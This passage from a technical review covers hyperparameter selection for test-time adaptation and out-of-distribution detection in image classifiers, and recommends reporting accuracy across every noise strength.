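Without adaptation, the model gets 18.0%. With full access to the labels, EATA is clearly the best of the three methods, but settings tuned on the other dataset made it worse than no adaptation. Choosing the settings that gave the most confident predictions failed badly for TENT and EATA, because a model can become confident by giving every image the same label. MEMO's resets prevent damage from building up, so its results stayed close to its best.

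No rule that used no test labels consistently matched the accuracy of choosing with all of them. Choosing with 100 labels usually came within about a percentage point. An accuracy of 30% measured on 100 images has a standard error of 4.6 points, so 100 labels are too few to separate two good settings, but they can reveal a setting that has severely reduced the model's accuracy.

Settings can also stop working when adaptation runs longer. When Cygert and colleagues repeated CIFAR-100-C ten times, TENT scored 28.7% with settings from another dataset and 60.4% with the best settings. A held-out test for an adaptive system should therefore run about as long as the system will.

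Later work has looked for better signals in unlabelled predictions. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) puts the class probabilities for all test images in a table, one row per image, and chooses the model whose table has the largest nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values). With two images and two classes, the norm is 1 if both predictions are evenly split, 1.41 if both are certain of the same class, and 2 if they are certain of different classes. Unlike plain confidence, the rule therefore penalises a model that gives every image the same label. It could mislead when nearly all images show one class. The paper reports large gains over other methods, but it combines this rule with a new way of adapting models, so the rule's own contribution is unclear.

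*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2019) estimates test error from labelled training-domain images and unlabelled test images. It extends the importance weighting of Sugiyama's team from inputs to a network's features, and reduces the variance of the estimate with a statistical correction. The method may help with moderate noise, where clean and noisy images still have similar features, but probably not with heavy noise.

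### Tuning detectors without outliers

Out-of-distribution detectors raise the same problem, since their users rarely know what outliers to expect. ODIN's settings were originally chosen with examples of outliers, and later researchers used adversarial examples or only in-distribution images instead (*Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2019). *Generalized ODIN* (2020) uses only in-distribution images to choose how much to perturb the pixels.

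Simulated outliers are another substitute, but someone has to choose their strength. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) compares its method with two older options, images of Gaussian noise and familiar images with adversarial changes, and notes that earlier work left open how to set the parameters that generate such images. *A Novel Data Augmentation Technique for Out-of-Distribution Sample Detection using Compounded Corruptions* (2022) needs no outliers for validation, but someone still has to choose the strengths of the corruptions it uses in training.

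The strength of the simulated noise can determine which detector performs better. In the earlier hypothetical comparison of two detectors, noise at σ = 0.08 would favour the one that reacts strongly to faint noise, and noise at σ = 0.38 would favour the other. Using pure noise as the simulated outliers is even riskier, because it is so easy to reject. A developer without real outliers should at least check whether the chosen settings change with the strength of the simulated ones.

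### Reporting accuracy at every strength

Averaging a score over severity levels implicitly chooses a distribution Q of noise strengths. For example, the Gaussian score in ImageNet-C gives equal weight to its five strengths and no weight to anything below 0.08, a mixture that few cameras will produce.

Publishing accuracy at each noise strength lets readers decide how much weight to give each one. In Siedel and colleagues' results, the networks trained at widths 0.03 and 0.106 both reach 87.3% accuracy at a test width of 0.07. A test at that width alone would not show that the network trained at 0.03 is 5 points more accurate on clean images and 36 points less accurate at a test width of 0.15.

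A useful accuracy curve starts at zero noise, includes the weak noise that cameras commonly produce, and continues until accuracy is close to chance. Each type of noise needs its own curve, with the RMS error given beside the strength parameter so that readers can compare types. For adaptive systems, the plot should also show the unadapted model. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compares three adaptation methods with the unadapted model, one corruption condition at a time.

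Researchers who publish the curve should also report how they chose the training strength, including which values they tried, which images they used to compare them, and how often they consulted the test data. If they chose the strength by looking at the curve itself, its highest points show the performance they could reach with that knowledge, and a developer without it should expect worse performance.
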